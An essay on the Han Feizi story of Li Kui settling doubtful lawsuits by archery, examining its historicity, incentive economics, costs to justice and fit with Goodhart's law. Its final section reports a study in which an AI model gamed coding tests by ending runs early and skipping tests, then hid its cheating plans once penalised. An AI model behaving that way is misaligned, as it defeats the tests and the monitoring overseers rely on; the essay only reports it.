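# Li Kui's archery lawsuits: what a Han Feizi story shows about incentives

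## The story, its source and its value as history

The story of Li Kui's archery order comes from a short anecdote in the *Han Feizi*, a Chinese book of statecraft from the third century BCE. Li Kui had governed a district for the state of Wei well over a century earlier. According to the anecdote, he wanted the people there to shoot well, so he ordered that when the right outcome of a lawsuit was unclear, whoever could hit a target should win. People practised day and night, and Wei then heavily defeated its neighbour Qin. The case interests students of incentives because Li Kui tied victory in court, which people already wanted, to a skill he wanted them to have, without paying for the practice or commanding it. How much the case can prove depends on the story's exact wording and on whether anything like it happened.

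### The text

The story is sixty-seven characters long in Project Gutenberg's Chinese text. Li Kui, governor of Shangdi ("the upper land") under Marquis Wen of Wei, "wished the people to be good at archery". He ordered people with a doubtful lawsuit to shoot at a target: "those who hit it win, those who miss it lose." Everyone then practised hard at shooting, "day and night without rest". When they fought the men of Qin, they defeated them heavily, "because the people were good at archery". These closing words repeat Li Kui's opening wish almost character for character, presenting the skill he wanted as the cause of the victory.

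The phrase for a doubtful lawsuit is *huyi zhi song* (狐疑之訟). *Song* means a lawsuit. *Huyi* joins the words for "fox" and "doubt" and means wavering or unable to decide; the traditional explanation is that foxes are wary animals. Read plainly, the phrase narrows the order considerably, because suits in which the evidence pointed clearly one way stayed with the ordinary procedure and archery settled only the rest. The phrase applies the doubt to the suit, not to a person, so it is uncertain who declared a case doubtful, though it was presumably the official hearing it.

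Another chapter of the *Han Feizi* tells a joke about an extreme case of such a suit. Two men from the state of Zheng go to court over which of them is older. One claims to be the same age as the sage-king Yao, and the other claims to be the same age as the Yellow Emperor's elder brother. Nobody can resolve the case, and the man who stops talking last wins.

The anecdote omits much that a court would have needed to know to apply Li Kui's order. If the two litigants took one shot each, the rule as worded would give a clear winner in only two of the four possible results, since both would win if both hit and both would lose if both missed. The parties may have shot again until one failed, or only one party may have shot at all, but both answers are guesses. The anecdote doesn't give the target's size or distance, although the Han Feizi does specify a target of five inches at ten paces in a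 passage on standards in chapter 32. It also includes nothing about whether an old or infirm litigant could send someone to shoot in his place. The date of the order and the name of the battle are missing too.

### Wei, Qin and the governor of Shangdi

Wei was one of three states formed when the great families of Jin, in northern China, divided Jin among themselves. *從吳起與商鞅的變法看戰國國家轉型*, an essay on the reforms of the period, quotes a later chronicle's entry on when the heads of the three families were first made lords. The first person listed is Wei Si, who was Marquis Wen. Carlin, in *Li Kui and the Advent of Legalism*, dates his reign to 445–396 BCE, while another reckoning gives 424–387 BCE.

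Wei's western neighbor was Qin, which completed its conquest of all the other states in 221 BCE. In Marquis Wen's day Wei was the stronger of the two, and it won a series of victories over Qin between 413 and 409 BCE. In the anecdote just before Li Kui's in the *Han Feizi*, a small Qin watch-post near the border is doing serious harm to Wei's farmers but is too minor a target to justify calling up troops. Wu Qi, governor of Xihe ("west of the river") under Marquis Wen's successor, takes it in a single morning with men to whom he has promised office, land and housing.

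Scholars dispute where Shangdi was. If it lay on the same frontier, that would be enough to explain why Li Kui wanted archers. Lin (2025), in *李悝爭議叢考*, a study of the controversies about Li Kui, argues that Shangdi and Xihe were the same commandery, the large district that such a governor administered. Li Kui and Wu Qi would then have held the same post under successive rulers. The name alone cannot settle the location, because the chapter containing the archery story also mentions a governor of a Shangdi that belonged to another state, Zhao.

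Little else about Li Kui is certain. According to Lin's reconstruction, he served first in the border commandery and later took charge of economic policy in the central government. Some scholars have identified him with Li Ke, whose name sounds similar. Lin treats them as two people, as did the historian Ban Gu in the first century CE, who listed a book by a Master Li among the Legalists, who relied on law and administrative method, and a separate book by Li Ke among the Confucians. On this view, Li Ke was chancellor of Zhongshan, a different territory, and the two were confused because they were contemporaries and few records of either survive.

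The economic policy was called "making full use of the land", and Ban Gu preserves the reasoning behind it in a passage that the essay on the reforms also quotes. A territory a hundred *li* square contains nine million *mu* of land. Subtracting a third for hills, marshes and settlements leaves six million *mu* of fields. Diligent farming adds three *sheng* of grain to each *mu* and careless farming loses the same amount, so the territory's harvest rises or falls by 1.8 million *shi*. (The sum works only if *sheng* is a slip for *dou*, a measure ten times as large.) In both this calculation and the archery order, the same population produces a great deal more or less depending on how hard it tries, and the official looks for a way to make it try.

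Li Kui's later fame rests mainly on a code of law, the *Canon of Laws* (*Fajing*), traditionally regarded as the ancestor of the laws of the Qin and Han dynasties. The evidence for it is poor, though Carlin still counts it among his reforms. The earliest claim Lin finds that Li Kui wrote the code dates from the Tang dynasty, about a thousand years after his death, and Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A New Perspective on the Han Legal System*, report that no Han or earlier source refers to it. Earlier scholars generally dismissed the *Canon* as spurious. More recent work allows that it may well have originated in real legal texts, though that would not show that Li Kui compiled them.

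Zhang and Zhang also give a reason to be cautious about dismissing late accounts. They studied a wooden slip from an ancient well in Hunan that lists forty-four chapters of early Han statutes in two divisions, with seventeen chapters on crime and punishment and twenty-seven on other matters. Some modern scholars had doubted later accounts of a two-part division in Han law, but the slip shows that those accounts had a basis in documents. The archery order is in any case better attested than the *Canon*, because its only source, the *Han Feizi*, is some nine hundred years older than the Tang accounts of that code.

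### The book and its thirtieth chapter

The story comes from the *Han Feizi*, a book named after Han Fei, a member of the ruling house of the state of Han who was executed in Qin on false charges in 233 BCE. In his *Introduction* to a volume of studies on the subject, Goldin (2013) distinguishes the man from the book. He and his contributors accept most of the *Han Feizi* as genuine, but parts of it have long been under suspicion, and one memorial is explicitly the work of Han Fei's rival Li Si. Goldin also warns that Han Fei adjusted what he wrote to the people he hoped to persuade. Most of the chapters address kings, and for many the intended audience is a matter of guesswork.

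The archery story is in chapter 30, the first part of the "Inner Collected Sayings" and one of six chapters of collected anecdotes that make up nearly a third of the book. Du (2020) describes how these chapters work in *The Mastery of Miscellanea*. Chapter 30 begins with a list of seven techniques for a ruler, followed by seven heading texts (*jing*), one for each technique, and then seven groups of stories. Each heading text opens with a brief teaching, followed by catchphrases that each refer to one story. The third heading text is about generous and reliable rewards. Its catchphrases include one about Wu Qi leaning a cart shaft against a gate and, directly after it, "Li Kui decided lawsuits by archery" (李悝斷訟以射).

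The catchphrase already drops the word "doubtful" (*huyi*), so the order seems to cover all lawsuits (*song*) rather than only the doubtful ones, as in the story. This does no harm in an index entry, since a reader who knew the story or turned to it would find the restriction there. Du compares the heading texts to tables of contents and aids to memory, and an aid to memory can be inexact. But a retelling that keeps only the catchphrase changes the story, because it turns Li Kui into a governor who abolished judgment on the merits altogether. This matters when estimating what the order did to justice, because a wrong verdict in a clear case is a different kind of loss from an arbitrary verdict in an undecidable one.

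Readers long took the heading texts for the original teaching, which W. K. Liao's 1939 English translation calls the "canon", and the stories for a commentary gathered to explain it. Du argues that many of the heading texts were more likely added later to story collections that already existed. The main evidence comes from the second half of chapter 30, where headings five, six and seven describe three distinct tricks for managing subordinates: confusing them with odd summonses, asking questions whose answers one already knows, and saying the opposite of what one means. The fifteen stories beneath them don't follow these distinctions. Nearly all are versions of three plots, and the same plots recur under all three headings.

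An especially telling pair of stories is split between the fifth and sixth headings. In the first, the ruler of Zhou loses a jade hairpin. His officials search for three days without success, other people he sends find it within a day, and the officials tremble at his insight. In the second, the same ruler demands a crooked staff, and the same events follow in nearly the same words. Someone who had collected the stories to illustrate the headings would probably not have separated these two. Du also points to the order of the seven headings. The first and fourth both warn against courtiers who control what the ruler hears, but the second and third, on punishment and reward, stand between them. A compiler free to arrange the teachings would probably have put the first and fourth together, whereas one who was labelling an existing sequence of stories had to follow its order.

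This evidence applies only partly to the archery story. The argument uses the story's heading, the third, for its place in the sequence, but the repeated plots belong to headings five to seven. Du also grants that we cannot always tell which layer came first, and some stories may have been added after the headings. Still, there is a real possibility that the tale of Li Kui circulated before anyone filed it under rewards, a word that does not occur in it.

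### How far the story can be trusted

The order is so far known from only one passage, though an independent ancient account may survive in a less familiar compilation. Even on the latest dating of Marquis Wen's reign, it ended more than 150 years before Han Fei died. The gap between the events and the written story is shorter by an unknown amount if the anecdote is older than the chapter, and longer if disciples or later writers supplied the stories, as some earlier scholars thought.

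Some details support the story. Li Kui was a real official of Marquis Wen, Wei did defeat Qin in war, and a governor facing Qin would have had good reason to want archers. The order was also feasible. Goldin holds that Han Fei wrote his essays in Qin, where a writer had no obvious motive to invent a heavy Qin defeat, although one so old may have embarrassed nobody. Nor does the *Han Feizi* flatter Li Kui, since chapter 32 cites him as a warning for deceiving his own troops with false alarms.

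The stories around it give less reason to trust it as history. Two stories earlier, a king of Yue sets fire to his own palace to test his system of rewards, and three thousand men on the left and three thousand on the right run into the flames in wet clothes. The chapter also shows that the same plot could be told about different people. Near its beginning, Duke Ai of Lu asks Confucius why his state is in disorder although he consults all his ministers. A variant follows immediately, labelled "it is also said", in which Yan Ying, a statesman of Qi, answers much the same question. The archery story has no such variant, but it too could first have been told about someone else, and Li Kui's reputation as a reformer would have made him a natural person to attach it to.

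A smaller difficulty is that Li Kui, as a governor, may not have had authority over lawsuits. You Yifei (2015), in *從軍區到地方政府*, uses excavated legal texts and inscriptions on weapons to trace how the commanderies of Qin turned from military zones into local governments. Their governors held military power first and gained authority over legal cases only after the early years of the reign that began in 246 BCE. If Wei's commanderies developed the same way, a governor in Marquis Wen's time would have had soldiers to train but no authority over lawsuits, and the story would reflect the institutions of a later age. Wei was a different state, though, and too little is known about its institutions for the comparison to be strong evidence.

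The order itself is therefore plausible but unproven. The final clause, which credits the victory to archery, is less trustworthy than the rest. Wei under Marquis Wen was reforming its administration and farming while it was beating Qin, and it also beat other states, which the archery practice of Li Kui's litigants can hardly explain. Isolating the effect of archery would require at least the name of the battle, the number of men from Shangdi who fought in it and some account of the fighting, and the anecdote gives none of these.

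## How the order produced archers and what it cost the courts

The logic of the archery order doesn't depend on whether Li Kui issued it. Deciding lawsuits by marksmanship could turn litigants into archers, but the courts would then reach verdicts without regard to who was in the right.

### Incentives in the *Han Feizi*

Choi (1989), in *Political economy of Han Feitzu*, argued that Han Fei's thought closely resembles modern economics. He identifies as one of its main conclusions that human behaviour is "amenable to incentives". People are frightened of snakes and caterpillars, yet fishermen handle eels and women gather silkworms, which look much like them, for profit. A farmer gives his hired hand good food and pay to get deeper ploughing, and the hand works hard for them. Neither acts out of affection. Rasmusen, an economist, and Zhao (2015) read Han Fei in much the same way in *Niccolò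 Machiavelli*, crediting him with the view that a ruler can make society orderly by paying attention to what people want for themselves.

Choi never mentions Li Kui or the archery order, but his argument extends naturally to them. He holds that scarcity makes people compete and that the rules they live under determine which activities are rewarded. If talking about strategy is rewarded more than fighting, a state will fill up with experts on strategy and have no soldiers. Li Kui wanted archers, so he issued an order that rewarded skill in archery.

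The order fits less well with another part of Choi's account. He thinks Han Fei's central worry was what economists now call rent-seeking, which means spending effort to capture existing wealth or privilege instead of producing more. A lawsuit over a field is an example, because the field is the same size whoever wins it, and the effort the two sides put into winning is normally wasted. Li Kui didn't reduce that effort but redirected it into archery practice, so that the state gained skilled archers.

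Choi's evidence is limited because he worked from English translations and treated most of the book as Han Fei's own writing, and he acknowledged that his account involved considerable reconstruction. But explaining the archery story requires only the modest claim that people will practise a skill if it helps them win something they want.

### Why litigants would practise

Suppose two farmers dispute a field and the official cannot tell whose it is. Under the order, the first farmer can improve his chances by practising archery. The second then has to practise to keep up, which gives the first a reason to practise more. If they are equally gifted and care equally about the field, they end up practising the same amount, and each has the same chance of winning as if neither had practised. But both are now better archers, and the governor can call on them in war.

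A standard model of such a contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, shows how much practice to expect. It rests on the assumption that each side's chance of winning is proportional to its practice. If one farmer practises *a* days and the other *b* days, the first wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). Let the field be worth 40 days' labour to each of them. The first farmer's expected gain, in days, is then

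40 × *a*/(*a* + *b*) − *a*.

An extra day of practice raises the expected value of his claim by 40*b*/(*a* + *b*)² days, so he should stop when that increase falls to one day, the time he spends on the extra practice. When both sides practise equally, the condition becomes 40/(4*a*) = 1, so each practises 10 days. Neither can do better by changing only his own practice time. Against a rival who practises 10 days, a farmer can expect a net gain of 8.3 days' labour if he practises 5 days, 10 if he practises 10, and 9 if he practises 15.

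Each farmer still wins half the time, and the governor gains 20 days of archery practice without paying for it. If neither farmer had practised, their chances would still have been even, and each could have expected 20 days' worth of field instead of 10. The practice also took time away from farm work, which was awkward for an official whose land policy depended on diligent farming.

Total practice falls when the field is worth less to one side than to the other. Leeson's *Trial by Battle* (2011) applies the same model to land disputes in medieval England, with formulas that allow for unequal stakes. If the field is worth 40 days to one farmer and 20 to the other, they practise about 8.9 and 4.4 days, and the farmer who values it more wins two times in three, whether or not he is the rightful owner. The governor gets 13.3 days of practice in total, instead of the 20 he would get if both farmers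 valued the field at 40.

The rule in the story also differs from the model. In the model a litigant wins by being better than his rival, whereas under Li Kui's wording he wins by hitting the target. The two rules coincide in one special case, when the parties keep shooting until exactly one of them hits and the odds of hitting rise in proportion to practice. An archer who hits three times in four will then win three suits out of four against one who hits half the time. If only one party shot, he would have no rival to keep up with and could stop practising once he was nearly sure to hit. The governor's choice of target would then matter a great deal, because people would need little practice for an easy target and would see no point in practising for a hopeless one.

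Why *everyone* practised "day and night" is harder to explain. Unlike the two farmers, most people in Shangdi presumably had no suit pending. If a man thought he had one chance in ten of facing such a suit, a 40-day stake would be worth only 4 days to him in advance, and the same calculation gives one day of practice. For people to practise much more than that, suits would have to be common, the stakes very high, or the skill lasting enough to help in many disputes. Poor shots could also have practised out of fear that a neighbour who shot well would invent a claim against them. If none of this applied, the anecdote is probably exaggerated.

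The scheme also depends on litigants shooting for themselves. In the English disputes that Leeson studied, the parties hired champions to fight for them, and the Abbot of Meaux once hired seven, at great cost, so that his opponent would be left with a second-rate one. If Li Kui had allowed hired archers, a few professionals could have shot in most of the suits, and the army would have gained only those few.

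### The objection from justice

Under the order, the better archer wins whatever the merits. Someone who lent grain to a neighbour and lost the record of it will probably lose the suit if the neighbour shoots better, even if the claim is entirely just. An old or injured litigant would be at a disadvantage in every such suit. The order would also do damage outside court, because people who shot badly would have reason to avoid lending or making any agreement that might end in a dispute, while good archers could be careless about their promises. Courts exist partly to make honest dealing safe, and the order weakens that protection for poor archers.

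The usual reply is that Li Kui's order covered only doubtful suits. If nobody could tell who was right, settling the suit by archery caused very little extra injustice. The reply has some force, and a count of wrong verdicts shows how much. The figures here are invented. Suppose a district hears 100 suits, 20 doubtful and 80 clear. Judges decide 55% of the doubtful suits and 95% of the clear ones correctly. Archery, which has no connection with the merits, gets 50% right.

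| How the suits are decided | Wrong verdicts by archery | Wrong verdicts by judges | Total wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judges decide all 100 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Archery decides the 20 doubtful suits | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Archery also decides 10 clear suits that litigants have made look doubtful | 15 | 3.5 | 18.5 |

If archery settles only the doubtful suits, the order adds one wrong verdict for every hundred suits heard. A governor facing Qin might accept that. Corrupt judges could even do worse than archery. If they got only 45% of the doubtful suits right, settling those suits by archery would prevent one wrong verdict per hundred heard.

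The order does more harm if litigants make clear suits look doubtful, as the last row of the table shows. A litigant who should lose a clear suit has a 5% chance of winning before a judge and a 50% chance at the target, so he has a strong reason to make the suit look doubtful. He could hide a document or bring a witness to contradict an honest one. Ten such suits raise the number of additional wrong verdicts from 1 to 5.5. Each clear suit that reaches the target adds 0.45 of a wrong verdict on average, nine times as much as a suit that was doubtful to begin with. Restricting the order to doubtful suits therefore limits wrong verdicts only if the official who decides which suits are doubtful is hard to fool.

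He must also want to apply it strictly. Leeson points out that people who receive what litigants spend on a dispute have a reason to encourage disputes. If judges auctioned contested land and kept the money, for example, they might pretend not to know who owned it. In Shangdi, litigants put their effort into archery practice, and Li Kui, as governor, benefited. Each doubtful suit gave people another reason to practise, so he had a motive to let his officials find doubt easily.

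### The book's own standards

The *Han Feizi* also contains grounds for criticising the order. Chapter 25's first rule for keeping a state safe is that reward and punishment should follow right and wrong. Li Kui's story appears under the heading on rewards in chapter 30, which suggests that whoever arranged the chapter saw winning a lawsuit as a reward, though one could dispute this. If it is, the order made that reward depend on skill with a bow. A defender can still say that nobody knows what right and wrong require in a doubtful suit, but that defence again depends on whether the doubt was genuine.

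A story about Zichan, a statesman of Zheng, suggests that more resourceful officials could often have resolved the doubtful suits. It is also in chapter 30, and appears again at the end of chapter 32 in Project Gutenberg's text. When two people brought a suit, Zichan separated them so they could not talk. He then learned the truth by telling each a reversed version of what the other had said. If such questioning raised the judges' success rate in the 20 doubtful suits from 55% to 75% (another invented figure), deciding those suits by archery would add five wrong verdicts instead of one. Officials who can settle hard cases by archery also have less reason to learn Zichan's methods.

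In a story in chapter 33 of the Han Feizi, Zigao, a disciple of Confucius serving as a prison officer, has a man's foot cut off as a punishment. The man later becomes a gatekeeper, and when Zigao has to flee for his life, the gatekeeper hides him. He explains that the punishment fitted his crime, and that he had seen Zigao search the law for a way to spare him and look unhappy at finding none. A litigant who lost his field because his arrow missed would have no comparable reason to accept the result.

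Other passages support the order. In one that Choi quotes, people don't quarrel with scales because scales cannot change a weight to suit anyone's wishes, and a good ruler's officials likewise cannot bend the law or take bribes. A target cannot take bribes either. But people trust scales because they measure the thing in dispute, which a target does not. The order also lets an official decide which suits are doubtful, so a litigant could bribe him at that stage.

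### Trial by battle and drawing lots

The closest historical parallel is trial by battle, which Leeson defends. From the Norman Conquest until 1179, English courts settled many land disputes by having champions fight with clubs when the evidence did not show who owned the land. Leeson argues that the land usually went to whoever valued it most, because that person would usually spend more on a champion. He doesn't claim that the rightful owner tended to win. Who won mattered because the court's decision tended to be permanent, since a holder usually needed the consent of his lord and his heirs to sell. Leeson counts the spending on champions as a cost, partly offset by the entertainment the fights gave spectators. That entertainment was a by-product of settling disputes, whereas Li Kui's whole purpose in settling lawsuits by archery was to produce archers.

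The defence applies only partly to Shangdi. Leeson concedes that willingness to pay for a champion is at best a rough sign of how much someone values land, because rich people can pay more. He notes that the courts seem to have barred battle between people of very different status, which would have reduced the problem. Practice time is a worse sign, because a poor farmer who needs the field badly may be the least able to leave his work for 10 days. Natural talent would distort the result further.

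The historian M. J. Russell found 598 English cases between 1200 and 1250 that mention trial by battle, including criminal cases, and champions fought in 123 of them. Leeson infers from this that most disputants settled once they could judge each other's champions, though other reasons may have prevented some fights. Litigants in Shangdi could also have settled without shooting, after watching each other practise. Their skill would then have influenced the terms of settlements as well as the verdicts.

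From 1179, the person holding the disputed land could choose a jury of twelve knights instead of trial by battle, and most did. Leeson argues that battle declined because land became easier to sell, so courts had less need to find the user who valued it most. Battle would also have declined if people with a good claim preferred a decision based on local knowledge.

Elster (1987), in *Taming Chance*, defends another way of deciding when the evidence is inconclusive. He argues that when we have no reason to prefer one option, we might as well choose at random, but that people dislike admitting this and prefer what he calls "the rituals of reason". One of his main examples is child custody, which he discusses in *Solomonic Judgments* (Elster, 1987). Unless one parent is plainly unfit, he regards custody disputes as typically indeterminate, and he assumes that a long fight harms the child.

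In a doubtful suit, drawing lots and holding an archery match would each find the truth half the time, but only the match gives litigants a reason to practise. Elster lists removing incentives for wasteful behaviour among the advantages of a lottery, because nobody can practise for a draw. With a lottery, the two farmers would each have saved 10 days of practice, and Li Kui would have had no archers. Compared with a lottery, his order in effect taxed litigants' time to produce archers.

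Elster also records an old complaint about choosing by lot. In fourteenth-century Florence, officials filled the city government by drawing the names of approved candidates from bags. Leonardo Bruni wrote in the early fifteenth century that this had ended fierce struggles over elections but had also removed people's motive for prudent conduct. Li Kui's order gave people a motive to practice archery, but a farmer who kept careful records of his boundaries gained nothing from them once his suit was decided by shooting.

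Drawing lots is also fairer to people who cannot shoot. An elderly litigant would have an even chance in an honest draw but very little chance against a practised archer. Elster argues that a draw's fairness depends on people believing it is unbiased. He recalls how Darius and his rivals agreed to give an empire to the man whose horse neighed first, and Darius won because he had arranged for his horse to meet a mare at the spot beforehand. Darius cheated by influencing the result, which is what the archery order was meant to make litigants work at doing.

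## Whether the story is a case of Goodhart's law

Li Kui wanted archers, so he rewarded people for hitting a target. Hitting it was a proxy, something people measure or reward in place of what they want. Goodhart's law and specification gaming are modern ideas about how proxies go wrong. The archery order looks at first like an example of both, because it made the result of a lawsuit depend on something unrelated to the dispute.

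### What the law says

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, stated the law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Officials may notice that two quantities have always moved together and try to control one by changing the other. But this changes the incentives of the people whose choices produced the pattern, so the pattern may disappear.

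The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." An essay on the difference, *goodhart as epistemologist*, argues that Goodhart was making a technical point, not objecting to targets in general, an objection that would have been odd for someone in his job. The wording affects how one judges Li Kui, because Strathern's version makes almost any rewarded target suspect, while Goodhart's requires one to name a regularity that held before the order and ask whether it then broke down.

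A standard illustration is the 1902 bounty on rats in Hanoi. The government wanted fewer rats and paid for each tail. Von Gaudecker and Stenhammar's *Proxy failure* explains with a causal diagram that killing rats had both reduced their number and produced tails, so the tails showed how many rats people had killed. The payment gave people a reason to cut off a rat's tail without killing it, so the count of tails could rise without the number of rats falling.

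Doing this was also specification gaming, a term from AI research for meeting the letter of a stated objective without achieving what its author intended. Specification gaming describes what people or machines do to score well on a measure, while Goodhart's law describes what happens to the measure.

No modern author seems to have applied either idea to Li Kui's order, so the comparison has to rest on the story itself. The Hanoi case suggests looking for a way people could have hit the target without becoming archers.

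### The governor's aim

For Li Kui's own purpose, hitting the target was a close proxy, because it required learning to shoot, which was the skill he wanted people to have. Chin points out in *Goodhart's Law isn't as useful as you might think* that people under pressure to reach a target can improve the system as well as distort it, and in the anecdote everyone in Shangdi gets better at archery.

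Some distortion was still possible. The order did not require a war bow, so a litigant could have practised with a light one, which is easier to hold steady but would do little harm to a soldier in armour. He could also have practised at only one distance. If the target resembled the five-inch one in chapter 32, it was about 12 centimetres across and 14 metres away, and a man could have become very good at hitting it without shooting far.

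Battle differs from target shooting because the enemy moves and shoots back, and the distance is unknown. When many archers shoot at a large body of men, range and speed may matter more than accuracy. But a steady draw and a clean release help at any distance, and a commander can train people who already shoot every day more quickly than beginners. Some of the skill probably carried over to battle, but we can't tell how much from the anecdote, which simply credits the victory to archery.

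Chapter 32 has a better example of Goodhart's law, also involving Li Kui. In Project Gutenberg's Chinese text, he repeatedly warns both wings of his army that the enemy is about to attack. No enemy comes, so the soldiers stop believing him and relax. Some months later Qin attacks and nearly captures the army. A warning keeps soldiers alert because they expect an attack to follow it, but Li Kui used warnings to control how alert his men were, and they stopped working. The story also shows why good marksmanship alone would not have guaranteed a victory over Qin.

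### The court's aim

If the purpose of a court is to find the truth, Li Kui's order made courts worse, because it replaced evidence with marksmanship and so led to wrong verdicts. That alone doesn't make the story a case of Goodhart's law. The law describes a good measure that stops being good once it becomes a target, and marksmanship had presumably never shown who owned a field.

Some people in ancient China might have seen a link between archery and honesty. According to the *She Yi*, a chapter of the Confucian *Book of Rites* (Chinese Text Project), ancient kings chose their lords and officers by their skill in archery, and archery revealed a man's virtue. The chapter is about shooting accompanied by ceremony and music, which is very different from two farmers shooting to settle a dispute over a field. But if upright people tended to shoot better, archery would have given a court some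 information about who was telling the truth.

The order would have destroyed that information. In the example of the two farmers with a field worth 40 days' labour to each, suppose the honest one starts with skill worth 3 days of practice and the dishonest one with skill worth 2. If neither practises and their chances are proportional to their skill, the honest farmer wins three times in five.

If both farmers practise for the lawsuit, each stops at 10 days' worth of skill, as in the earlier calculation, but that total now includes the skill he started with. The honest farmer therefore practises for 7 days and the dishonest one for 8, and each wins half the time.

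The story closely fits Goodhart's 1975 wording, because a regularity connecting honesty with archery collapses once litigants have a reason to practise. But the same practice also raises the farmers' combined skill from 5 days' worth to 20, which is what the governor wanted.

### Clearer failures in the same book

In the story that follows Li Kui's in chapter 30, a man who lived near the Chong gate in the state of Song grew badly emaciated while in mourning. The ruler took this as a sign of the man's love for his parents and made him an official. The next year more than ten people wasted away and died in mourning. Emaciation had been a fairly good sign of grief when people had little to gain by starving themselves. The promotion gave ambitious people a reason to starve themselves too.

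The next story is about the King of Yue, who was planning to attack the state of Wu and wanted his people to think little of death. He saw an angry frog and bowed to it from his carriage, explaining that it had spirit. The next year more than ten men offered him their heads. In a second version, men reason that a king who salutes a spirited frog would honour a brave man even more, and some cut their own throats. The king wanted men who would risk their lives fighting Wu, but these men could no longer fight.

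Chapter 30 cites both stories as proof of the power of reward and praise, though a modern reader may see them as warnings. The mourning story ends with the argument that children mourn their parents out of love, and if reward can encourage even that, a ruler can certainly use it on his people. The first frog story ends with the remark that praise is enough to kill people. The second goes on to describe the king's soldiers fighting without a thought of turning back, so a ruler might have accepted a few suicides in exchange for such soldiers.

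The king's love of courage appears again in chapter 7, this time as a warning, alongside the example of King Ling of Chu, who liked slender waists, so many people in his state went hungry. Choi quotes both examples to show that people respond to what they can gain, using a translation in which women "went on a diet". The Chinese text refers to starving people, without specifying women. Chapter 7 uses the examples to advise rulers to hide their likes and dislikes, because ministers will otherwise pretend to be whatever the ruler admires. For example, Zikuai, the ruler of Yan, admired worthy men, so his minister Zizhi made a show of refusing the state and ended up taking it from him.

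Li Kui could safely announce what he would reward because good shooting is much harder to fake than modesty. A story about musicians in chapter 30 shows what happens when a ruler can't check each person's skill. King Xuan of Qi always had three hundred men play the pipes together. A scholar named Nanguo asked to join them, and the king was pleased and gave him a state food allowance. After King Xuan died, his successor preferred to hear the players one at a time, and the scholar ran away, presumably because he couldn't play. He had met the king's literal requirement by taking a place in the band, which makes him the book's clearest example of specification gaming. Li Kui's order was more like the successor's audition, provided that litigants had to shoot for themselves.

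Marquis Zhao of Han used the same kind of behaviour to test his attendants. He closed his hand, pretended to have lost a fingernail and urgently demanded that they find it. Some cut off one of their own nails and presented it as the one he had claimed to lose, and he learned which of them were dishonest.

### Why the target had to be fixed

The *Han Feizi* also explains what makes a target a useful test. According to chapter 41, in Chinese Notes' *Han Feizi 韓非子*, the tip of a sharpened arrow shot at random always hits some spot as fine as a hair, but nobody would call this good archery, because there was no fixed target. Only legendary archers such as Yi can be certain of hitting a five-inch target at ten paces. (Ten paces is so short that the number may be a copyist's error.) Chapter 32 contains almost the same passage, and chapter 27 says briefly that hitting something small by shooting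 wildly is not skill.

The reasoning is sound. Every arrow lands somewhere, so a hit is evidence of skill only if somebody chose the spot beforehand. Even then, a single hit may be luck. If an archer who hits one time in five and another who hits four times in five each shoot one arrow, then in 4% of matches only the worse archer will hit. Li Kui's fixed target prevented litigants from claiming a random landing place as a success, but measuring their skill with much confidence would have taken several arrows each.

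The passages are about how a ruler should judge advice. If he has no fixed standard, a clever speaker can make any speech seem to hit the mark. Once he sets one, according to chapter 32, even intelligent people become afraid of missing and stop making reckless claims. Both chapters recommend practical results as the standard, and since these are what a ruler wants from advice, this need not conflict with Strathern's warning about targets. Applied strictly, that standard would have required Li Kui to reward success in battle. Target shooting was a substitute he could observe in peacetime.

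### A comparison with AI

Goodhart's law is relevant to AI because developers train many AI systems by rewarding a score. Goodhart himself co-wrote a paper on the subject, *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks, rewarding it if its code passed a set of automatic tests. The model learned two ways to earn the reward without writing code that worked. It exploited a bug to end the program before all the tests had run, and it triggered an error that made the testing software skip tests.

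The model and the litigants of Shangdi both directed their effort at what the rule, as written, rewarded. OpenAI's rule rewarded passing the tests even if the code didn't work, just as Li Kui's rewarded hitting the target regardless of who was in the right.

But OpenAI's researchers had not intended their model to avoid the programming, whereas Li Kui meant litigants to work at their archery. A farmer who practised day and night was doing what the governor had hoped for, since Li Kui himself had used the courts for a purpose other than justice.

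The litigants also obeyed openly. They won by shooting at the target, as the order required, and everyone could see them practising. The model cheated by exploiting a fault in the tests, and when the researchers penalised it for writing down its plans to cheat, it learned to hide the plans and kept cheating. A litigant in Shangdi would have done something similar if he had found a way to get a hit recorded without shooting an arrow.
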